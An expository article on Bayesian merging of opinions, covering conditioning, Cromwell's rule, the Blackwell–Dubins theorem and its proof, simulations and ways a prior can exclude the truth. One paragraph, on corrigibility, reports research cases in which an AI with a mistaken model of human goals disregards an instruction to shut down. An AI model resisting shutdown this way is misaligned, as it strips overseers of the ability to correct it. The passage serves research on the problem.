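# Bayesian merging of opinions, and why a prior that excludes the truth never corrects itself

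## Priors, evidence and why a probability of zero never moves

Bayesian merging of opinions is the process by which people who start with different probabilities come to hold nearly the same ones after seeing the same evidence. It matters to the Bayesian account of learning because many Bayesians let people start with any opinions that obey the rules of probability, so whatever agreement they reach has to come from the evidence. Roughly, shared evidence makes their opinions merge when they agree at the outset about what is possible, but it cannot correct someone who has given the truth a probability of zero.

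A Bayesian learner spreads probability over a collection of hypotheses, called the *hypothesis set*. The learner's probabilities before taking in some evidence are the *prior*, and the probabilities afterwards are the *posterior*. The learner gets from prior to posterior by *conditioning*, which means replacing the probability of each hypothesis with its probability given the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks conditioning into two steps. The learner first assigns zero probability to every possibility that the evidence contradicts, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The probabilities of any two surviving possibilities therefore stay in the same ratio.

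### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a bent coin is one of two kinds. The "high" kind lands heads 60% of the time and the "low" kind 40%. Ana gives each kind a prior of 0.5. Before the first toss, she has four possibilities: high and heads (0.3), high and tails (0.2), low and heads (0.2), low and tails (0.3). The coin lands heads. That rules out the two possibilities with tails. The remaining two have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, which she scales up to 0.6 and 0.4. Her posterior for "high" is 0.6.

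The same step is quicker to calculate using odds. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A head multiplies the odds on "high" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a tail multiplies them by 2/3. A head and a tail therefore cancel, so the total change in the odds depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

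Ben watches the same tosses but starts with a prior of 0.1 for "high", or odds of 1 to 9. When heads lead by ten, both learners' odds have grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which puts Ana at 98.3% and Ben at 86.5%. When heads lead by twenty, which takes about 100 tosses if the coin really is high, they are at 99.97% and 99.7%. Their odds still differ by a factor of nine, as they did at the start, but the evidence is now so strong that this factor makes little difference to their probabilities.

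A third observer, Cleo, is certain that the coin is low. Her prior for "high" is zero.

### The derivation

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis $H$ after evidence $E$ as

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

If $P(H)$ is zero, the posterior is also zero, however well $H$ would have predicted $E$. This follows from the definition of conditioning, $P(H \mid E) = P(H \text{ and } E)/P(E)$, because "$H$ and $E$" cannot be more probable than $H$ alone. Bayes' theorem is a less secure route to the same result, since the usual definition of $P(E \mid H)$ divides by $P(H)$ and so breaks down when $P(H)$ is zero. The posterior from one observation is the prior for the next, so further observations leave the probability at zero. In odds, 0 : 1 times any finite likelihood ratio is still 0 : 1 (Arbital, *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*). The same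 reasoning applied to "not $H$" shows that a probability of one never falls.

The derivation assumes that $P(E)$ is above zero. If Cleo had been certain that the coin had two heads, she would have given a single tail probability zero, and conditioning on it would have meant dividing by zero. The rule would then have given no answer, so it could not have revived the hypotheses she excluded. With the bent coin she never gets even that warning, because a low coin can produce any run of heads and tails. After a hundred heads in a row, she concludes that a low coin has produced an extremely unlikely run, and she still puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 40%.

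Enough evidence can outweigh a very small prior, but not a prior of zero. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, a single rival holds the rest, and each observation is twice as likely under the hypothesis as under the rival. Twenty observations multiply the odds by $2^{20}$, about 1.05 million, which makes the hypothesis and its rival about equally probable.

| Observations | Prior of 1/2 | Prior of one in a million | Prior of zero |
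|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 51% | 0 |
| 30 | 99.9999999% | 99.9% | 0 |

If the prior had been one in a billion, ten more observations would have made up the difference. Each further thousandfold reduction in the prior requires about ten more observations, so a learner can start out very sceptical and still be persuaded, but no finite number of observations can raise a prior of zero.

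### Cromwell's rule

The ordinary rules of probability allow a prior of zero, but in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (1980) thought it "unreasonably rigid" to hold out against all possible evidence. He proposed an extra requirement that, when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them be given probability zero. He called this Cromwell's rule. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, Oliver Cromwell was camped outside Edinburgh in 1650, trying to persuade the Church of Scotland not to support the return of Charles II, when he asked it to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

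Lindley's best-known illustration comes from his textbook *Making Decisions*, quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's rule*. He advised the reader to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese", even if only one in a million. Otherwise, the reader would be unmoved even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

The rule doesn't apply to logical truths. Once a long and accurate calculation has established the millionth digit of π, Lindley saw no need to reserve any probability for the other nine digits. The rule also needs restating for quantities that vary continuously. Someone who spreads probability evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1, gives zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.5, and no prior can give each of uncountably many values a positive probability. This person can still learn that the coin is very nearly fair,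 because every interval around 0.5 has a positive probability that evidence can increase. Lindley's version for such cases is that no open interval, however narrow, should have probability zero.

Philosophers call a close relative of the rule Regularity, and they dispute whether rationality requires it. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony each defended it in 1955 with a betting argument. Someone who gives a possible event probability zero should be willing to give away a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the event happens. That person cannot gain from the deal and may lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that exposure to a possible loss is a weaker objection than the sure loss faced by people whose probabilities violate the probability axioms. Conditioning also creates new zeros. A learner who takes $E$ as certain permanently gives "not $E$" probability zero, even if $E$ came from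 a misread instrument. Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of conditioning, which allows evidence to be uncertain, avoids adding such zeros but leaves earlier ones in place.

The rule is useful in disputes, whatever its standing as a norm. If two scientists favour different theories, they can look for an experiment whose result the theories predict with very different probabilities, and the result will largely settle the matter. Lindley pointed out that this fails if either scientist has given the other's theory a probability of zero.

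People usually assign a zero of this kind through a modelling assumption, without stating it, as a series of examples in Lindley's paper shows. A scientist watches a long string of ones and zeros and assumes that each digit is an independent toss of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. This opinion is consistent, but the scientist has learned nothing from the data. A second scientist allows the coin any bias and so can handle the run of zeros, but fails when the digits strictly alternate. Half of them are ones, so this scientist also forecasts an even chance each time. Letting each digit depend on the one before it handles alternation but fails on the repeating block 011, where a one is sometimes followed by a one and sometimes by a zero. Letting each digit depend on the previous two handles that block, but each model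 in the series excludes a pattern that the next one allows. Lindley advised working with a simple model while giving it a probability near one rather than exactly one, and being ready to abandon it when the data look wrong.

### Opinions about endless sequences

Each of Lindley's scientists has an opinion about the whole string of digits, including the part nobody has seen yet. The mathematics of merging represents such an opinion as a *probability measure over infinite sequences*, which gives a probability to every event built up from finite stretches of data, such as the first toss being heads, the first hundred all being tails, or the proportion of heads tending to 0.6 in the long run. The probabilities of all finite opening strings are enough to specify the measure. They must be consistent, so the probability of "heads, tails" must equal that of "heads, tails, heads" plus that of "heads,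 tails, tails".

Two heads in a row have probability 0.36 if the coin is high and 0.16 if it is low. Ana began with probability 0.5 on each hypothesis, so she gives two heads the average, 0.26. She gives heads on the first toss a probability of 0.5, so after seeing one head, her probability for another is 0.26/0.5, or 0.52. Her hypotheses and prior combine into a single probability measure, and conditioning it on the tosses so far gives her forecast for all later tosses.

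Statements about the long run usually hold only *almost surely*, which means with probability one. A high coin could land heads forever, but the probability of $n$ heads in a row is $0.6^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. All the sequences in which the proportion of heads fails to approach 0.6 together have probability zero. Whether a statement holds almost surely depends on the probability measure. The 'proportion of heads tends to 0.6' event has probability one under the high coin, zero under the low coin, and one half under Ana's prior.

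A result that holds "with probability one" can sound far more reassuring than it is if it doesn't say whose probability is meant. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every $p$, a fraction $p$ of the events to which the forecaster gives probability $p$ come true. A. P. Dawid proved that every Bayesian is calibrated with probability one. Lindley identified the "catch": the probability in Dawid's theorem is the Bayesian's own. This is how the theorem can hold even for the scientist who went on forecasting an even chance through 100 zeros. Being sure that the coin was fair, the scientist gave 100 zeros in a row a probability of only $2^{-100}$, and so was almost certain that the forecasts would not go that badly wrong. An observer with a different measure need not share that confidence.

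### How far apart two forecasts are

To say that two learners come together, one needs a measure of the gap between them. The *total variation distance* between two probability measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. When there are only finitely many outcomes it equals half the sum of the differences, outcome by outcome. For a single toss of the high coin and the low coin:

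$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.6 - 0.4| + |0.4 - 0.6|\big)$$
$$\phantom{d} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.$$

The distance runs from 0 to 1. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that it is 0 only when the two measures are identical, and 1 only when some event has probability one under the first and zero under the second. The distance also depends on how many future tosses are included. Over three tosses, the high and low coins are 0.296 apart, and the event with the largest difference in probability is a majority of heads. Over the whole infinite sequence, they are at distance 1, because the proportion of heads tends to 0.6 with probability one under the high coin and zero under the low coin.

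The distance between Ana's and Ben's forecasts of the entire future equals the gap between their probabilities for "high", because each forecast is a mixture of the same two coins and those coins are at distance 1. The gap starts at 0.4, falls to 0.12 when heads lead by ten and to about 0.002 when they lead by twenty. The same tosses move Ana and Cleo further apart. Cleo's probability stays at zero while Ana's climbs, so the distance between their forecasts goes from 0.5 to 0.98 and on towards 1. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when the distance between two people's forecasts goes to zero.

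In AI safety, an AI is *corrigible* if it accepts and assists its overseers' efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes the aim as a system that stays open to such changes "if it goes astray". A machine that learns what people want could be in Cleo's position, with a prior of zero on the truth. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) notes that robots that learn this way take human input as evidence about which of their hypotheses is correct, without considering whether any of them is. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which an AI with a mistaken model of a human's goals disregards an instruction to shut down, and argued that a mistaken prior could cause the same failure.

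## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem: learners who agree on what is possible come to agree

Ana and Ben end up with almost identical forecasts, while Ana's and Cleo's forecasts move apart on the same tosses. Ana and Ben disagree about how likely things are, but they give probability zero to exactly the same events. Cleo gives probability zero to the proportion of heads tending to 0.6, and Ana gives that event probability one half. Blackwell and Dubins proved that two people's opinions merge if they give probability zero to the same events, whatever kind of observations they make.

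Let $P$ and $Q$ be two people's probability measures over infinite sequences of observations. $Q$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to $P$, written $Q \ll P$, if every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. The relation can hold in one direction without holding in the other. Ana's measure is an equal mixture of the two coins, so an event has probability zero under it only if it has probability zero under both coins. Cleo's measure is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to Ana's, but Ana's is not absolutely continuous with respect to Cleo's. When the relation holds both ways, as it does for Ana and Ben, the measures are *mutually absolutely continuous*.

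At the other extreme, two measures are *mutually singular* if some event has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second. Their total variation distance is then 1. The high coin and the low coin are an example.

These definitions are more demanding than they look because they cover events about the whole infinite sequence. Both coins give a positive probability to every finite string of heads and tails, so two people who were each certain of a different coin would agree about what is possible in any finite number of tosses. Their measures are singular only because they imply different long-run frequencies of heads.

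### The theorem

Suppose two people see the same observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and update by conditioning. After $n$ observations, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire remaining future is

$$d_n = \sup_E \big|P(E \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n) - Q(E \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)\big|,$$

where $E$ ranges over all events and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if $Q \ll P$, then $d_n$ tends to zero $Q$-almost surely. If $P \ll Q$ as well, then $d_n$ also tends to zero $P$-almost surely, so both people are certain in advance that their forecasts will merge. The proof requires $P$ to supply a proper forecast of the future for each possible past, which was true of every natural probability measure the two authors knew of.

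Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, reproduces the page where Blackwell and Dubins interpret their result. They say that two people whose opinions agree only about which events have positive probability are certain that, after some finite number of observations, the distance between their opinions will become small and stay small. Parmigiani takes this to mean that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree once they have enough data in common.

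The one-sided version shows why the theorem has to specify a probability measure. Cleo's measure is absolutely continuous with respect to Ana's, so merging holds Cleo-almost surely. Cleo is certain that Ana will become convinced the coin is low. Ana gives the high coin a probability of one half, and if the coin is high, the distance between their forecasts tends to 1, so she thinks merging is only as likely as not. Absolute continuity is also nearly necessary for merging.

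Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) point out in *Merging and testing opinions* that $Q$ can be the process that actually generates the data, rather than anybody's opinion. The theorem then implies that the forecasts of a learner with measure $P$ eventually become accurate. If the coin is high, for example, Ana's forecasts merge with those of someone who knew that from the start.

Leonard Savage had published a result of this kind in 1954, and Blackwell and Dubins referred readers to it. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, explains that Savage assumed independent observations from a single unchanging source, such as repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Blackwell and Dubins dropped that restriction, so each observation may depend on earlier ones in any way. According to Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, their theorem appears to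 be the first general mathematical result about the convergence of successful forecasters' predictions.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof follows a single number, the likelihood ratio between the two people's measures. After $n$ observations it is

$$Z_n = \frac{Q(x_1, \ldots, x_n)}{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n)}.$$

Take Cleo's measure as $Q$ and Ana's as $P$. The ratio starts at 1. If the first toss is heads, it becomes 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and if the first toss is tails, it becomes 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Ana considers the two results equally likely, so the value she expects after the toss is 1, which is where the ratio already stands. The same is true at every later stage and for any pair of measures with $Q \ll P$, since

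$$\sum_x P(x \mid \text{data})\,\frac{Q(\text{data}, x)}{P(\text{data}, x)} = \sum_x \frac{Q(\text{data}, x)}{P(\text{data})} = \frac{Q(\text{data})}{P(\text{data})}.$$

Mathematicians call a process a *martingale* if its expected next value always equals its present value. Here the expectation uses $P$.

**The ratio converges.** Joseph Doob's martingale convergence theorem implies that a nonnegative martingale converges to a finite limit $Z$ with probability one. Because $Q \ll P$, the probability of any event under $Q$ is the integral of $Z$ over that event with respect to $P$. In the coin example, $Z$ is 2 on sequences in which the proportion of heads tends to 0.4, and 0 on those in which it tends to 0.6, so Cleo's measure is Ana's with the weight of the first group doubled and the second group removed.

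The limit is also positive $Q$-almost surely, because the probability under $Q$ that $Z = 0$ is the average of $Z$ over the sequences where $Z = 0$, and that average is zero.

**The distance depends on how far the ratio still has to move.** After $n$ observations, the weights that convert $P$'s forecast into $Q$'s are $Z/Z_n$. The total variation distance between two measures is half the average amount by which such weights differ from 1, which gives

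$$d_n = \frac{E_P\big[\,|Z - Z_n| \,\big|\, x_1, \ldots, x_n\big]}{2 Z_n}.$$

The numerator is the expected distance under $P$ between the ratio's current and final values. Suppose Ana's current probability for the low coin is $a$, so the ratio is $2a$. It will end at 2 with probability $a$ and at 0 with probability $1-a$, so its expected remaining movement is $a(2 - 2a) + (1-a)(2a) = 4a(1-a)$. Dividing by $4a$ gives $1-a$, so the distance between Ana's forecast and Cleo's equals the probability Ana still gives to the high coin, which Cleo excludes.

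**The numerator goes to zero.** This needs an argument, even though $Z_n$ tends to $Z$. A very small chance of an enormous rise in the ratio could in principle keep the expected movement large. Nielsen gives a short proof that avoids the problem. Since the ratio is a martingale, its expected rises and falls from here must balance, and the expected movement is twice the expected fall. Falls are easier to control than rises, because a ratio that cannot go below zero cannot fall by more than its present value, $Z_n$. For any small number $\varepsilon$, the expected fall is then at most $\varepsilon$ plus $Z_n$ times the probability of a fall greater than $\varepsilon$. Putting this into the formula for the distance gives

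$$d_n \le P(\text{the ratio will fall by more than } \varepsilon \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n) + \frac{\varepsilon}{Z_n}.$$

The first term tends to zero because the ratio converges. The second tends to $\varepsilon/Z$. Since $Z$ is positive $Q$-almost surely, we can make this limit as small as we like by choosing $\varepsilon$ small enough, which completes the proof.

The last step fails when the coin is high, because the ratio of Cleo's probability for the data to Ana's then tends to zero. The amount by which the ratio will still change also shrinks, but no faster than the ratio itself, so the distance does not go to zero.

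The ratio $Z_n$ is also the number of dollars a gambler will have after $n$ observations if they start with one dollar and bet according to $Q$ at the odds implied by $P$. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, used such betting to restate the result without assuming a true probability measure. Either two forecasters' forecasts converge in total variation, or at least one forecaster is discredited, in the sense that a gambler can grow rich without limit at that forecaster's odds.

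### A sceptic and an optimist watch a coin

QuantEcon simulates two people with opposite opinions about a coin whose probability $p$ of landing heads could be anything between 0 and 1. The sceptic's prior is Beta(1, 8). Its density, $8(1-p)^7$, is concentrated on coins that rarely land heads. The optimist's prior is the mirror image, Beta(8, 1), with density $8p^7$. Before the first toss, the sceptic gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the optimist gives it 8/9.

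Beta priors are easy to update. Someone who starts with Beta($a$, $b$) and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses has the posterior Beta($a+k$, $b+n-k$) and gives heads on the next toss a probability of $(a+k)/(a+b+n)$. The prior acts like a record of $a$ heads and $b$ tails from earlier tosses.

An observation by Savage, included in Blackwell and Dubins's paper, shows why the theorem applies to this pair. If two people regard the tosses as independent once the bias is known, one person's measure over sequences is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's exactly when the same is true of their priors over the bias. Both densities here are positive at every bias strictly between 0 and 1, so neither person excludes a range of biases that the other allows, and their measures over sequences are mutually absolutely continuous.

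In the first simulation, a coin with a bias of 0.65 is tossed 600 times and lands heads 386 times. The total variation distance between the sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts of the whole future falls from 0.99 to 0.23. That is still a sizeable gap, although the sceptic now gives heads on the next toss a probability of 63.5% and the optimist gives it 64.7%. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two people give to the same event. Here that event is roughly that the long-run proportion of heads will be above 64.1%, which the optimist puts at about 62% and the sceptic at about 38%.

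The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover these 600 tosses, because the simulation fixed the bias at 0.65 and both people's priors give probability zero to a long-run proportion of exactly 0.65. The two opinions still merge because, with priors as smooth as these, both posteriors come to resemble the same bell curve, centred on the observed proportion of heads and with a width that doesn't depend on the prior. This follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

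To match the theorem's assumptions, QuantEcon then drew a new bias from the sceptic's prior for each of 80 simulated sequences. Opinions should now merge with probability one. On every sequence the distance was smaller after 2,000 tosses than at the start, but it often shrank slowly.

| Tosses | Mean distance over 80 sequences | Sequences with distance below 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.489 | 14% |
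| 2,000 | 0.299 | 68% |

The slowest sequences came from coins with a bias below 0.004. The optimist's prior density at 0.004 is about $10^{-16}$, compared with nearly 8 for the sceptic. The theorem still applies because the optimist has not excluded such coins, but the optimist needs to see many tails before giving them substantial probability.

As in the proof, the likelihood ratio (the sceptic's probability for the data divided by the optimist's) converges. When the proportion of heads tends to $p$, the ratio tends to $((1-p)/p)^7$. For the coin with a bias of 0.65, this limit is about 1/76. After the 600 tosses, the ratio was about 1/59.

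### How fast and how steadily opinions merge

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. In the simulation with a fixed bias of 0.65, the distance averaged over all possible runs of tosses is 0.519 after 100 tosses, 0.183 after 1,000 and 0.058 after 10,000. This average is roughly $5.85/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many tosses.

The square root arises because the centres of the two posteriors approach each other faster than the posteriors narrow. The centres are $7/(n+9)$ apart, which is roughly proportional to $1/n$, while the widths shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The posteriors' overlap depends on the gap between their centres relative to their width, and this ratio shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the posteriors had narrowed as quickly as their centres approached each other, both people would have converged on the same bias, but the distance between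 their forecasts would have stayed large.

Ana and Ben merge much faster because they have only two coins to consider. When the coin is high, the distance between their forecasts shrinks exponentially on average.

Nor does each observation have to bring people closer. QuantEcon shows this with a quantity that can take only five values.

| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under $P$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
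| Probability under $Q$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The two measures start at a distance of 0.2. The first observation reveals whether the value is in the group {1, 2} or the group {3, 4, 5}. If the value is in the first group, $P$ divides its probability equally between 1 and 2 while $Q$ is certain of 2, and the distance rises to 0.5. If it is in the second group, the distance falls slightly, to about 0.17. The person with measure $Q$ gives the first group a probability of 0.2 and so expects a distance of 0.233 after the observation. The person with measure $P$ gives it 0.4 and expects 0.3. Both therefore expect the first shared observation to increase their disagreement. A second observation reveals the exact value, and the distance falls to zero.

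Disagreement can therefore rise temporarily before opinions merge, and people who grow further apart after seeing the same data haven't necessarily reasoned badly.

Blackwell and Dubins also warned that only forecasts that take the observations into account merge. Before the first toss, Ana's and Ben's forecasts for the tosses after the thousandth are 0.4 apart, and so are their forecasts for the tosses after the millionth. The distance shrinks when they see the intervening tosses and condition on them.

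### What the two learners have to share

The learners in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem begin with different priors and receive the same information. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns people who share a prior but receive different private information. Aumann proved that their posteriors for an event must be equal if those posteriors are *common knowledge*, meaning that each person knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

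Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives a short proof. It starts with the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between the two people. This set divides into pieces according to what the first person might have learned, and that person's posterior for the event must be the same on every piece, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The posterior therefore equals the shared prior's probability for the event, given the whole set. The same is true of the second person's posterior, so the two posteriors are equal.

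Conversation can produce this common knowledge. In one of Liang's examples, a number from 1 to 9 is drawn at random, and Bob and Carly want to know whether it is 3 or 4. The number is 1, but Bob learns only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and Carly only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each knows how the other's information works, but not what the other has learned. Bob announces a probability of 1/3 and Carly announces 1/2. Neither learns anything from this, so they announce the same probabilities again. If Bob had known that the number was 4, 5 or 6, he would also have started at 1/3, but he would then have inferred from Carly's first announcement that it was 4 and raised his probability to 1. Because he repeated 1/3, Carly can exclude 4, and her probability falls to 1/3, the same as Bob's.

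Under Aumann's theorem, people agree on the probability of a single event as soon as their posteriors are common knowledge, whereas under the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, their predictions about the whole future merge in the limit. Neither theorem applies directly to people who differ in both their priors and their information.

Learners whose forecasts of future observations merge may still disagree about what explains those observations. A comment on *understanding the merging of opinions with increasing*, a LessWrong introduction to the theorem, gives an example in which Charlie tosses a coin and reports the results to Alice and Bob. They consider three possibilities: the coin is fair, it always lands heads, or it is fair but Charlie reports only the heads. Alice gives these 40%, 40% and 20%, and Bob gives them 40%, 20% and 40%. Charlie then reports nothing but heads. Both abandon the first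 possibility, but Alice ends up favouring the second over the third by two to one, while Bob favours the third over the second by two to one. No further reports will change those ratios. Their forecasts of Charlie's reports still merge, because he would report only heads under either remaining explanation.

Blackwell and Dubins also assumed *countable additivity*, which means that when infinitely many events can be listed one after another and no two can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage's axioms for personal probability don't require countable additivity, and Pomatto and colleagues show that merging can fail without it. Two measures can then assign the same probability to every finite string of observations but different probabilities to events that depend on the whole infinite sequence. Someone whose prior is a mixture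 of the two has excluded neither, but the evidence can never favour one over the other. Countable additivity prevents this because the probabilities of the finite strings then determine the probabilities of all other events.

### Small disagreements that add up

A theorem Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 shows how easily absolute continuity can fail. It applies to people who regard the observations as independent and have no unknown quantity to learn about. The distribution they expect may change from step to step and may differ from person to person.

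The theorem uses a measure of overlap between the two people's distributions for the $m$-th observation. For outcomes $x$ with probabilities $p_m(x)$ and $q_m(x)$, the overlap is

$$\rho_m = \sum_x \sqrt{p_m(x)\,q_m(x)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the outcomes vary continuously. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they are mutually singular. Suppose the distributions at each step are mutually absolutely continuous. Kakutani proved that the measures over the whole sequence are then either mutually absolutely continuous or mutually singular, with nothing in between. They are mutually absolutely continuous exactly when the shortfalls $1 - \rho_m$ have a finite sum.

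This follows from the likelihood ratio $Z_n$, because the expected value of $\sqrt{Z_n}$ under $P$ is the product of the first $n$ overlaps. If the shortfalls have an infinite sum, this product tends to zero, so the ratio must too. For the high and low coins, the overlap on each toss is $2\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 0.98. The product is about 0.13 after 100 tosses and tends to zero, which confirms that the coins are singular.

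When disagreements fade over time, either outcome is possible. QuantEcon compares two people who both expect normally distributed observations with standard deviation 1. One expects every observation to have mean 0, and the other expects the $m$-th to have mean $\mu_m$. The overlap for that observation is $e^{-\mu_m^2/8}$, so the test is whether the sum of $\mu_m^2$ is finite. It is finite if $\mu_m = c/m$, because the sum of $1/m^2$ is finite, but not if $\mu_m = c/\sqrt{m}$, because the sum of $1/m$ grows without limit. The table shows the distances after 100 observations when $c = 2$.

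| Mean expected for observation $m$ | Distance for the next observation | Distance for the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| $2/m$ | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| $2/\sqrt{m}$ | 0.08 | 1 |
| 2 every time | 0.68 | 1 |

In the first row, both distances tend to zero and the opinions merge. In the second, the two people agree more and more closely about the next observation, or any fixed number of future observations. The distance between their forecasts of the next ten is 0.24 after 100 observations and about 0.025 after 10,000. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer call this *weak merging*. But the distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at exactly 1, because an event that depends on infinitely many observations can combine all the remaining small disagreements.

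## Different ways a prior can leave out the truth

By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, a learner's forecasts merge with the true probabilities if the learner gives probability zero only to events whose true probability is zero. A prior can fail this condition in several ways. Some do little harm because the learner still predicts well over any practical horizon, but others leave the learner certain of something false. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time illustrates most of these differences.

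### A hypothesis missing from a list

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a learner considers the biases 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 but gives 0.6 a prior of zero. Conditioning can never raise that zero. The learner instead becomes certain of 0.5, which predicts the tosses slightly better than 0.7 does, and the forecast probability of heads on the next toss remains 0.1 too low.

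A learner whose prior gives the true hypothesis a positive probability, however small, has a *grain of truth*. If that probability is $w$, the learner's probability for any string of data is at least $w$ times the true probability. The learner therefore gives positive probability to every event with positive true probability, and the learner's forecasts merge with the true probabilities.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that the size of the grain also limits the number of mistakes. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts every toss with certainty, the learner gives it a prior of one in a million, and the learner always bets on the outcome it considers more likely. Whenever the learner loses a bet, it gave the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to all the data so far falls by at least half. That probability can never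 fall below one in a million, so the learner loses at most 19 bets, however long the sequence.

In another of Leike's examples, forecasts merge without a grain of truth. A learner is certain that a coin is fair, but the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tail and is fair from then on. A run of $n$ heads is $(4/3)^n$ times as likely under the true process as the learner thinks, so there is no fixed $w > 0$ for which the learner's probability of every event is at least $w$ times the true one. But with probability one a tail eventually comes up, and every later forecast is exactly right. The theorem still applies because it requires only that the true process be absolutely continuous with respect to the learner's measure.

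Now suppose the learner's list for the 60% coin is longer and gives positive weight to every bias that is a ratio of whole numbers, except 0.6. The weight of 0.6 remains zero, but the list includes 0.59, 0.601, 0.5999 and others arbitrarily close to 0.6. The posterior moves towards biases closer and closer to 0.6, so the forecast of the next toss converges to 0.6.

### A smooth prior over the bias

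A uniform prior over a coin's bias gives every exact bias probability zero, so it has no grain of truth whichever coin the learner faces. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the learner gives heads on the next toss a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ (Laplace's rule), which still converges to the true bias.

For the whole future, however, the total variation distance between the two forecasts is always 1, no matter how many tosses the learner has seen. This is because the proportion of heads still tends to exactly 0.6 with probability one under the true process and probability zero under the learner's measure. The next table shows how the distance depends on the horizon when 600 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads.

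| Tosses forecast | Distance from the true process |
|---|---|
| The next one | 0.0002 |
| The next 10 | 0.0025 |
| The next 1,000 | 0.17 |
| The next 100,000 | 0.80 |
| All of them | 1 |

The learner is still unsure whether the bias is nearer 0.59 or 0.61. This uncertainty hardly affects a forecast of ten tosses, but the number of heads in 100,000 tosses would show which value is nearer.

Laplace's rule merges only weakly with each coin, meaning that its forecast of any fixed number of future tosses becomes accurate, almost surely under the true process. No learner can merge fully with every coin. As QuantEcon explains, full merging with a coin requires the prior to put positive probability on that coin's exact bias, and a prior can do this for only countably many biases.

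Whether the difference matters depends on the question. Someone betting on the next toss loses almost nothing by using Laplace's rule. But if the coin's bias is exactly 0.6, someone who wants to know whether it exceeds 0.6 never finds out. Their probability that it does keeps fluctuating, and after any large number of tosses it is about as likely to be near 10% as near 90%. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) concludes that decisions based on weakly merging beliefs are nearly optimal if the agent is patient enough.

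These learners can also be compared by their likelihood ratio, which is the learner's probability for the data divided by the true probability. With a grain of truth, the ratio never falls below a fixed positive number. With an even prior over the bias, it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and in the example of 600 heads it is about 1/26. Leike cites a theorem by Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky showing that if the ratio shrinks more slowly than exponentially, meaning that its logarithm divided by $n$ tends to zero, the forecasts become accurate on all but a vanishing fraction of occasions.

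The exceptions can continue forever, so this is slightly weaker than weak merging. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and a forecaster is certain of heads except on tosses 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, when he gives heads a probability of one half. The ratio halves only on those tosses, so it declines far more slowly than exponentially, but the forecaster is still wrong by one half infinitely often.

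### A truth outside the support

Suppose the learner is sure that the coin favours tails, and spreads its prior evenly over biases from 0 to 0.4. The true bias is still 0.6. The posterior concentrates near 0.4, the highest bias the learner allows. If 60% of the tosses are heads, the posterior mean is about 0.39 after 100 tosses and 0.399 after 1,000. The forecast probability of heads on the next toss tends to 0.4, which is 0.2 too low.

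This learner and the one who uses Laplace's rule both give a bias of exactly 0.6 prior probability zero, but they treat nearby biases differently. The *support* of a prior is the set of hypotheses whose every neighbourhood has positive prior probability. A bias of 0.6 is in the support of the even prior from 0 to 1, but not in the support of the prior that stops at 0.4, which gives the interval from 0.59 to 0.61 zero probability.

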